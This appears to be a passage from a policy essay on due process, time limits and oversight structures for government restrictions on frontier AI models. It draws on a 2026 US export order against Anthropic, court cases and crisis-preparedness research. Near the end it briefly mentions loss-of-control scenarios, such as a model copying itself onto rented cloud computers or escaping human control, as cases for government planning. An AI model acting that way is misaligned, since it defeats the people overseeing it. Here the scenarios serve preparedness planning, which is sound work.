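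Trump could still have ordered an early authorisation, but everybody would have seen which number in the published standard he was overriding. The companies had planned around the standard, and Pfizer announced in mid-October that it would not apply before late November. On 10 December the outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, for Pfizer's vaccine. The next day the White House chief of staff reportedly told Hahn to authorise it by nightfall or resign, though Hahn disputed this account. The FDA authorised it that evening. By then the vaccine had met the standard, so any pressure changed the timing by only a few hours.

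The standard delayed the vaccine while thousands of Americans were dying of Covid every week. Pfizer announced its first result on 9 November and applied for authorization on the 20th, so waiting for the safety data took about eleven days. The full delay may have been longer, since Pfizer had dropped an earlier look at its data after talks with the FDA. But the standard also gave people who distrusted the president some reason to accept the decision.

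Publishing a threshold before an AI model is tested would also make it harder for officials to avoid unpopular action, because an official who did nothing after the model crossed the threshold would have to explain why.

### Ways to organise the decision

The United States has traditionally used independent commissions to keep decisions out of party politics. A commission has several members from both parties who serve overlapping fixed terms, so a new president cannot replace them all at once. Secure tenure matters most when the right decision is unpopular. White House tapes from 1971 record President Richard Nixon pressing the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for looser monetary policy before the next election. The chairman went along with much of it even though he could legally refuse, so secure tenure protects officials who resist pressure but does not guarantee that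 they will.

Congress could instead require several agencies to sign an order. Suppose that each of three agency heads would sign an improper restriction 30% of the time and a needed one 90% of the time, and that they decide independently. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Signatures required | Improper restrictions that pass | Needed restrictions that pass |
|---|---|---|
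| One agency, acting alone | 30% | 90% |
| Two of the three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 73% |

Requiring all three signatures protects strongly against punitive restrictions, but it also blocks more than a quarter of needed ones. That rule suits a long ban, while two signatures would be better for a short emergency order. The calculation assumes that the three heads decide independently, which they would not if the White House telephoned them all on the same afternoon. Even then, a reluctant official who has to sign personally may ask for the evidence first. In June no other department had to review Lutnick's order, so none had the chance to ask for evidence before it was issued.

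Expert panels with recorded votes leave the decision to officials but show when those officials depart from the evidence. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was convincing. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021. Three advisers resigned, and Congress investigated. Without the vote, few people outside the agency would have known that the approval was unusual. An AI panel would often have to meet in private, though it could still publish the vote count and a short statement from each side.

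A government can also give conflicting jobs to separate agencies. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency, and some complained that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency.

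The split removed the conflict from the regulator's legal duties, but many of its staff came from the old agency and kept their habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found signs that the regulator still leaned towards promoting nuclear power. Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with nothing to gain from new reactors delays them too readily. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

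Congress separated investigation from regulation in the same year it broke up the AEC. It made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, fully independent of the Transportation Department, whose aviation agency writes the safety rules. The board cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but it can say publicly that the regulator made a mistake, and the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. An AI investigator with the same duties could expose officials who had ignored a danger, which a developer's lawsuit would not do.

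The Pentagon dispute shows why such a division matters. Michael negotiated with Anthropic over the contract and then assessed how dangerous the company was. He may have been right about the danger, but a negotiator who has just failed to get his terms is a poor judge of it. If someone outside the negotiations had made the assessment, the Pentagon would have had better evidence against the charge of retaliation.

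Political favours need a separate remedy. In 1971 Nixon told a senior Justice Department official to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT. An ITT subsidiary was pledging money for the next Republican convention. The department settled the case that summer, and the suspected bargain became public only through a leak. Since 1974 the department has had to publish proposed antitrust settlements, invite comments for 60 days and get a judge's approval. The company must also disclose most of its contacts with officials about the settlement. Judges almost never reject a settlement, so the law works mainly by making lobbying visible. A developer whose model gets an exemption or an unusually quick review could disclose its contacts with officials in the same way.

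### What the Supreme Court left in place

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had acted lawfully, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire such officials.

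The ruling affects about two dozen agencies, including those that deal with product recalls and air crashes (Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it produces "a President who emerges with far greater power than ever before". The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve (World Socialist Web Site, *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve*, 2026). An AI commission could hardly claim the same exception, because in 2025 the Court described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body in the tradition of the country's first national banks.

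| Option | What remains possible in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Several members, fixed terms and public votes | The president can fire a member who votes the wrong way |
| Several signatures | Congress can still require them | All the signers serve at the president's pleasure |
| Expert panel | Recorded votes and published dissents | Officials can ignore the panel or replace its members |
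| Separate investigator | A body with its own staff and a duty to publish | The president can fire its leaders |
| Published standard | A legal duty that a court can enforce | Officials may change the standard, though openly |

A commission therefore offers much less protection than it did before June 2026, but it may still be worth having. A president who wants a different result has to dismiss somebody publicly, which is harder than applying pressure in a private phone call. Panel members can be dismissed too. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines.

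Congress can assign some of the review of AI restrictions to people the president does not control. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could investigate the restrictions but not administer them, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars an official whom Congress can remove from carrying out the law. A statute could also require a court, whose judges have life tenure, to approve any restriction lasting longer than a few weeks. The president has gained more control over the people who apply a rule, so the rule's wording and the court's power to enforce it now matter more.

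### Democratic control and capture by industry

Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the destiny of the armed forces, and people make a similar complaint about independent regulators. If a commission wrongly bans a useful model or allows a disastrous one, voters cannot remove its members, whereas they can vote out a president who was responsible for the decision. This is a strong argument for letting elected politicians decide how much risk to accept. A party that wins an election on a promise to restrict AI less should be able to raise the risk threshold for every developer.

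Voters' control over policy is a much weaker argument for letting politicians apply the threshold to a named company than for letting them set it. Voters gain no such control when a minister treats two models with the same test results differently. An elected leader may sometimes need to override the test, for example because withdrawing a model would leave hospitals undefended during an attack. The law could allow this if the leader signs the override and reports the reason to Congress. Voters would then know whom to blame, which they often don't when officials act through unsigned requests.

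Experts can also serve the industry they are supposed to regulate, a problem called regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulated companies usually get the rules they want, because each has a lot of money at stake while the harm is spread over millions of people who hardly notice it. Shielding a regulator from the president does not prevent capture, and may make it worse by excluding a politician who could object.

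The aducanumab approval shows how close a regulator and a company can become. FDA staff worked with the manufacturer, Biogen, on a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, and congressional investigators later found that the two had met unusually often and had not properly recorded some contacts. The resistance came from the outside advisers. Frontier AI has a smaller pool of experts, and many work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

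Excluding everyone with ties to AI developers would leave a panel that did not understand the models. Developers' staff could give evidence and answer questions without voting. Voting members could come from universities, hospitals, banks and security firms, and could declare their investments and agree not to join a developer for a year or two afterwards. Some would still have a stake in the decisions. For example, a member from a bank that wants early access to a hacking model may vote to release it. Recorded votes would at least let outsiders check whether members kept siding with the companies they had ties to.

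## Written reasons, time limits and appeals

Even a well-designed panel will sometimes restrict the wrong model, and the developer then needs a way to get the decision changed. In June Anthropic had good lawyers and almost daily meetings with officials, but it never got a ruling from anyone outside the administration that had restricted it.

### What a company needs in order to answer

De Mooy wants developers to receive decisions in writing, with the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials applied. She also wants a specified way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to another government authority. These protections depend on one another. Suppose a regulator suspends a model because testers say it wrote a working attack on a hospital network. A developer given only that conclusion can do no more than insist that the model is safe. With the prompts and test logs, it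 could repeat the test that afternoon and might find that the testers had used a version without its filters.

An order should state what the developer must do to have it lifted. This matters even when the officials are right, because the developer's engineers can then start fixing the fault at once. Any appeal has to go to someone other than the official who signed the order, because that official has a reputation to protect.

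### Foreign-investment review and the Ralls case

The United States already gives companies some of this in another field full of secret intelligence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Since 2018 it has worked to this timetable:

| Stage | Longest duration | What happens |
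|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | The committee looks for a security risk, with an intelligence assessment due within 30 days |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | The committee negotiates conditions or prepares a recommendation |
| President's decision | 15 days | The president blocks the purchase or lets it go ahead |

The timetable has a loophole, because a buyer who is running out of time can withdraw with the committee's permission and file again, which restarts the review period. In September 2024 the committee let Nippon Steel refile its bid for U.S. Steel, which moved the decision past the presidential election. President Biden blocked the purchase the following January. A deadline for decisions about AI models would need a rule against restarts, or it would fail when politicians want more time.

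The committee used to review deals without showing companies the evidence against them. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near a US Navy site, and notified the committee only afterwards. The committee imposed temporary restrictions, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the wind-farm companies. Ralls had been able to make its case, but it had not seen the evidence it needed to rebut.

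In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, traces the court's reasoning. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but it did not clearly bar a claim that the procedure violated the Constitution. Ralls already owned the companies, so the government was depriving it of property. The court then weighed what Ralls stood to lose, how far a better procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden that procedure would place on the government. It concluded that before the president's final order, a company must at least be told of the action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it.

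The same weighing would favour a developer after officials recall its model. The developer could lose a great deal, the two sides often disagree about what the model did, and officials can easily share a test log. The government's need for speed can justify acting before a hearing, provided that the hearing follows soon. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine without a prior hearing, partly because the operator could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

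Under *Ralls*, officials do not have to disclose classified evidence, so they could classify the test results on an AI model and give its developer very little. British law is stricter in one comparable area. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order must learn enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the security-cleared advocate who represents his interests. Officials could likewise give a developer a summary of the evidence, for example that its model attacked a certain type of industrial controller, without revealing how the NSA found out.

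The ruling also depended on Ralls already owning the property. In a developer's case, the government could cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument would be weaker in defense of the June order than against a company that had lost only its foreign sales, because the order took away Anthropic's American sales too.

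Ralls won in court but did not get its wind farms back. The government handed over 3,487 pages on 21 November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, almost 26 months after the president's order. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the committee still did not change its mind about the sale. If an AI developer had to wait that long for the government's evidence, its model would be obsolete by the time the evidence arrived.

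Most companies never get as far as a court. The committee opened 168 investigations between 2008 and 2012, and companies withdrew during 38 of them. Only Ralls's case reached the president. Wakeman explains that a company would often rather abandon a deal than have a president publicly call it a security threat. AI developers have the same reason to give way quietly, so the government should provide reasons and evidence automatically, without waiting for a company willing to sue.

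### Why export control offers less

A developer that receives an export letter is in a weaker legal position than Ralls was. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can normally set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. But section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from that Act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions concern civil penalties, so a company can demand a formal hearing only if the government seeks to fine it for disobeying an export order.

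The exemption left FedEx little to argue in court. The company had paid $370,000 and later $500,000 to settle charges that it had carried goods abroad without the required licences. It then sued over the Commerce Department's view that a carrier can be liable without knowing about the violation. Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote for the appeals court that FedEx could argue only that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To succeed, it had to show that the department had broken a clear and mandatory command in the statute, not just made an ordinary mistake of law. FedEx lost, and Millett called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

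Under this standard, a court could have left the June order in place even if it was unlawful. Anthropic has a strong argument that using a model is not an export, but the government has a reasonable answer, so a judge might treat any error as an ordinary one. The lack of the public process required by section 4817 is a better ground for a challenge because the statute spells out the steps. Even so, Lutnick's second legal ground, the military-intelligence regulation, might have saved the order. *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law* about a different export rule, calls such challenges "relative long shots".

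A constitutional claim has better prospects, because the 2018 export statute does not expressly rule out all judicial review, and the court in *Ralls* heard a constitutional claim despite a bar on judicial review. Ordinary review also allows a judge to do much more. Judge Lin, for example, checked Hegseth's label against the record.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also hears appeals against its own actions. Its *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of those actions 45 days to appeal to the under secretary in charge, who must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. Is-informed letters are not among the actions that the rules exclude from appeal. The under secretary's decision is final, and the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. In an appeal in June, Anthropic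 would have been asking the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule his boss, Lutnick. These rules do not provide an appeal to another authority, though De Mooy describes one as a minimum right that companies already have under export controls.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, challenged the June order in court before Anthropic did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada and could not do their jobs without Anthropic's models. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing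 that it could never win back the ground it lost to competitors during the shutdown. Anthropic did not join the case. When asked for comment, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the statutes and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It added that every frontier model can find software flaws, so the order singled out Anthropic's for a common ability (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). It also stressed that Anthropic had cut off its access only because the government threatened penalties. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, Legion had a letter showing that officials had caused its loss. A formal order can therefore be better for customers than a private telephone call.

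Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex. That right resembles the property that won Ralls its case, but is weaker. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before officials withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The government could argue that an order to an AI company also affects its customers only indirectly. Legion could reply that the order was aimed at foreign users and so applied directly to its Canadian developers.

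No judge ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and no other challenge to the order is known to be pending. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane).

Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts normally decide only live disputes, but they make an exception for a wrong that ends too soon to be litigated and is likely to happen to the same party again. In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) the court applied the exception to a temporary order that had lasted 57 days, and the June order lasted only 18. Lutnick had also reserved the right to bring the restriction back. But Legion wanted the order cancelled, and it had already been lifted by July, so the small company had little reason to keep paying lawyers. Officials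 who lift a restriction after two or three weeks will rarely have to defend it before a judge, unless the law requires a review while it is still in force.

### Why emergency measures outlast emergencies

The June order ended quickly, but it had no end date, and emergency measures with no end date tend to stay in place. An official who lifts a restriction a week before an attack may lose her job, but if she leaves it in place a year too long, the customers it harms seldom trace the harm to her. Ending a measure is also harder than renewing it, which usually takes only a signature, because she has to persuade colleagues who have come to rely on it.

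The export rules that Lutnick used are an example. Congress used to put end dates on its export statutes. Whenever one lapsed, as Millett recounts, presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The last such period lasted 17 years, from August 2001 until Congress passed a permanent statute in August 2018, and throughout it the official emergency was partly that Congress had not renewed the old statute.

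Congress had tried to stop this kind of drift with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A Senate committee had found four emergencies still in force, the earliest from the banking crisis of 1933, and about 470 special powers that presidents could use because of them. The Act requires the president to declare an emergency formally, name the powers he is using and renew the declaration every year. It also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Under the original Act, the two houses could end an emergency by simple majority votes that the president could not veto.

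The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can override the executive only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act accordingly in 1985, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

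About 50 national emergencies were in force at the start of 2026, most of them as the basis for sanctions. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Some of these renewals are defensible, since relations with Iran never returned to normal. But the annual renewal has become a formality, and for more than 40 years Congress mostly ignored its duty to consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

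Several bills would make emergencies expire unless Congress approved them. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would give Congress 30 days to do so, and approval would last a year. The original bill exempted emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it would not have affected most existing ones. It would not have affected Lutnick's letter either, because an is-informed letter doesn't require a declared emergency.

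Pennsylvania has used the reversed default. In May 2021 its voters decided that a governor's emergency should end after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That August the legislature let the state's opioid emergency lapse against the governor's wishes, although overdose deaths were close to a record. The rule worked as intended by ending the emergency when legislators did nothing, but it did not make them judge the evidence well.

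### Higgs's ratchet and the record of sunset clauses

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises leave government permanently larger, because it grows suddenly during a war or depression and then shrinks only part of the way back. US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and was still about $2.9 billion in 1925. The fourfold increase between 1916 and 1925 overstates the effect, because prices had risen a great deal and the government was paying interest on its war debt. Governments also tend to grow as economies grow, even without a crisis, so spending figures alone cannot prove Higgs right.

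His claim about legal powers has better support. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for use against Germany. President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every American bank for several days, and in 1977 Congress adapted its peacetime powers into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Some emergency powers disappear, as most American rationing and price controls did soon after the Second World War. People faced these controls whenever they shopped, and businesses wanted them gone. A restriction on one AI model would have fewer and less visible opponents.

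Sunset clauses are the usual remedy, and their record is mixed. Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, one of the other two, lapsed in March 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for about 25 years, until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 took over.

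Texas has had more success. Since 1977 it has set end dates for most state agencies, and a commission with its own staff investigates each agency before the legislature votes on keeping it. The state has closed roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others. It probably helps that the commission has to produce new evidence and does not run the agency under review. By contrast, legislators who voted to renew the surveillance laws relied heavily on the agencies that used them for information. An end date on an AI restriction should therefore come with a new test by a team that did not request the restriction.

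### A timetable for restricting a model

The following timetable is for a model already on sale. The five-day review comes from the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld. The 14-day limit comes from the federal courts' rule on temporary restraining orders. Under that rule, an order that a judge issues without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to a longer one.

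| By | Officials | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | Reproduce the reported problem and tell the developer what they saw | Shares its records and can offer a fix |
| Hour 24 | Sign an interim order that cites a statute and expires on day 14 | Can propose a milder measure, such as blocking one function |
| Day 2 | Send the reasons, the unclassified evidence and a list of results that would end the order | Repeats the tests and starts repairs |
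| Day 5 | A reviewer from outside the issuing office decides whether the order stays in force | Has already sent written objections |
| Day 10 | A separate team reports the results of a second test to both sides | Submits its fix for testing |
| Day 14 | Choose an outcome from the closed list, or the order lapses | Complies or appeals to a court |
| Day 30 | Any extension by a judge ends | Can offer the model again unless officials have imposed a full restriction |

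De Mooy proposes a closed list of five outcomes, each with a written rationale tied to published standards:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Under this timetable, only a judge could grant the delay, and only once. Closing the list prevents officials from just continuing to talk. It could also prevent them from bargaining for unrelated promises, if every condition had to address a finding about the model. When Lutnick lifted the June order, he cited Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for future models, which may be good policy but had nothing to do with whether Fable was safe to put back on sale.

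Under these rules the June order would have lapsed on 26 June, five days before Fable returned. Anthropic's repair took more than two weeks, so officials could reasonably have argued for extending the order by a few days, and customers might have waited just as long. But Anthropic would have known by 14 June what it had to prove, and someone outside Lutnick's office would have examined the order by 17 June.

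Allowing the model's release when time runs out is similar to the mining law, under which an order to stop mining expires after 30 days unless officials have held a public hearing. This default also puts the burden on the side that can finish the test. Executive Order 14409 has no such default for its 30 days of early access.

### When time runs out before the test is finished

One objection to time limits is that a dangerous model could go back on sale because a testing laboratory was short of staff. How serious this objection is depends on what else officials could do at the deadline. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model that had failed one test led to a loss of 32 units, banning it led to a loss of 40, and delaying it two weeks for a second test led to a loss of 19.5, including 2 from the delay itself. An extension is therefore the best choice, provided that the testers finish.

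Now suppose that they have only a probability *p* of finishing in each two-week period. They will need 1/*p* periods on average, so the expected loss is:

2/*p* + 17.5

If *p* is 50%, the loss is 21.5, and extending is still the best choice. If *p* is 10%, the loss is 37.5, which is more than the loss from releasing the model. Extending makes sense only when *p* is above about 14%. For a popular model, the loss from two more weeks off the market might be 10 units instead of 2, and extending would then make sense only if *p* were above 69%.

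A judge deciding on an extension should ask whether the testers are likely to finish soon. A judge with no technical training can assess this from a work plan, a list of completed tests and an explanation of the delay.

These figures would be misleading if a wrong release could be catastrophic. If it did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a ban would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 4%, and officials would not need the second test. Despite the default, they could still choose restriction from the closed list on the evidence they already had, as long as they put their reasons in writing and a statute gave them the power. The default allows a model's release only when officials are unwilling to make that case or cannot persuade a judge that they need more time.

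| Rule for an unfinished test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release without exception | Gives officials the strongest reason to finish | Punishes honest delays and may free a dangerous model |
| The agency extends its own order | Fast, and the experts stay in charge | The deadline means little |
| A judge extends it once | An outsider checks whether the testing is on course | Judges may defer to officials on security |
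| Congress votes on an extension | Voters can see who is responsible | Too slow, and makes one company's product a party question |
| Release in stages, starting with verified users | Limits the harm from a mistake in either direction | Useless once anyone can download the model |

Extension by a judge looks like the best of these options for most models, though judges tend to defer to the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure makes the court look more passive than it was, because the government changed or withdrew some applications after judges objected. An AI court would have an advantage over the surveillance court if the developer, or an advocate with security clearance, could answer the government's claims. A rule against second extensions would limit the damage from a judge who approved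 every request.

The default also gives a developer a reason to stall. The developer could send the testers incomplete records, answer questions late and wait for day 14. The law could pause the time limit while the developer withholds something the testers have reasonably asked for, and let the judge settle disputes about what is reasonable. Similarly, the committee that reviews foreign investments can reject a filing if the parties don't answer its questions in time.

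Open models need a different default before their first release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If officials apply for an extension before the deadline, the developer could be required to wait for a judge's ruling. The judge would also need a deadline, perhaps a week, because an overloaded court could keep a model off the market just as an overloaded laboratory could.

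## Preparing before an emergency

Officials cannot meet a timetable that gives them six hours to reproduce a jailbreak and ten days to finish a second test unless the government already has testers. Finding testers, giving them secure computers and deciding who can call on them takes far longer than an emergency allows.

### Why an unprepared government improvises

In June 2026 nobody in the US government was clearly responsible for dealing with a dangerous model, and worried companies called senior officials. An office that knew it was responsible could have started planning in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

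Officials had also never tested their powers on a hosted model, so they used the export letter, which they knew from chip sales. A morning's rehearsal with a lawyer and an engineer would have shown them that a company that can't check its users' nationality has to cut off everyone. Lutnick may have wanted that result, but then he would have learned from the rehearsal that he needed a different law.

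The shortage of people who can judge the evidence is harder to fix. An employee works about 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping six testers on duty around the clock takes 29 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Assuming each costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, they would use up nearly three-quarters of CAISI's $10 million budget. Testers on call at home would cost less, but they would still need to know the model and have access to it before they were called.

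The administration has taken some steps to recruit technical experts. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register, gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies. A presidential memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI also calls for a reserve of outside experts, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*. A reserve suits rare emergencies because its members can keep their ordinary jobs. But many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, so the government would have to decide in advance who may evaluate a competitor's product.

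### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

Governments usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then planning for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government did not plan for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI disaster well enough to apply such a rule.

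As an alternative, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose asking what a government must be able to do, as defence and disaster planners already do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask, without knowing how likely this is, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency make the cloud company shut the computers down.

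The method starts with a set of scenarios. Planners left to themselves tend to choose whatever is already on their minds. Of the 15 scenarios that US disaster planners adopted in the mid-2000s, 12 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose three yes-or-no questions for each of four threats (AI-enabled hacking, loss of control, concentration of power and biological weapons) and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For hacking, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the ability is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit a combination, the planners choose the most severe. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers) for the 32 combinations.

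The planners then list government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For every capability in every scenario, raters write down their reasons and then answer five questions:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
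- **Effectiveness:** on a scale of three, does it make no noticeable difference, help partly or change the course of the crisis?
- **Side effects:** on a scale of three, does it cost only money and effort, or does it do lasting harm or hurt people who faced little of the danger?

Raters judge an action at the earliest moment when three conditions hold: the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. This keeps them from crediting a shutdown that officials could have ordered only with hindsight.

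The planners apply a decision rule that fits the government's priorities. They do not add the scores together, because a high score for effectiveness could then hide severe side effects.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
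| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except decisive-only. Containing a deployed model came first under that rule, which it met in 32% of the library's scenarios (about nine). Mobilising institutions met it in just 4% (about one).

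The team suggests that, if this pattern holds up, a government could begin preparing before it has agreed how much risk to accept. But the rules agree in part because four of the five accept any action that helps at least partly. The only rule with a higher bar changed the order. A government that cares most about stopping a crisis outright would still have to choose between better coordination and better means of containment.

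The findings on improvisation are more useful. The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities mostly need to be prepared in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the ratings were for something a government would need but couldn't improvise. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for hacking. For the last two, existing health and cybersecurity agencies can do part of the work.

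Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Raising each to 98% would increase that to 78%. A government that spends everything on one excellent testing laboratory may gain little if nobody has the authority to act on its results.

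These findings are tentative. The research team did the rating itself, and no capability had more than two ratings. Effectiveness scores are informed guesses where no state has ever acted. A full study would have several experts answer five questions about each of 1,820 pairs (65 × 28). The worst-case results rest on only seven existential scenarios. Weighting every scenario equally also gives the most influence to whichever kind is most common in the library. The pilot shows that a small team can carry out the method, but no government should base a budget on its ranking.

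The method also doesn't establish when to act or whether a particular government already has what it needs, so officials would still need triggers, a response ladder and an audit of their own agencies.

### Plans and exercises elsewhere

Earlier American work went deeper into fewer threats. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well federal agencies could detect and respond to an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The following year the research organisation RAND outlined a response plan for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues complain that such studies are too narrow. But a narrow plan is easier to rehearse, and a plan for loss of control would cover the threat for which their own pilot found the largest gap.

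Britain has the most suitable institution, the National Capabilities Assessment, which checks whether the government can respond to crises of any kind. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for flaws in the results. But the risk register treats AI as a chronic, slow-moving problem, so this assessment is currently the only way Britain prepares for a sudden AI crisis. No department is responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

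China has gone furthest in writing AI into its ordinary emergency system. A 2007 law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger to monitor. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity, and tell providers what to do in each phase. However, Zhang and colleagues find that the existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security faults. They recommend also requiring developers to test for catastrophic abilities and to commit in advance to what they will do if a model has them.

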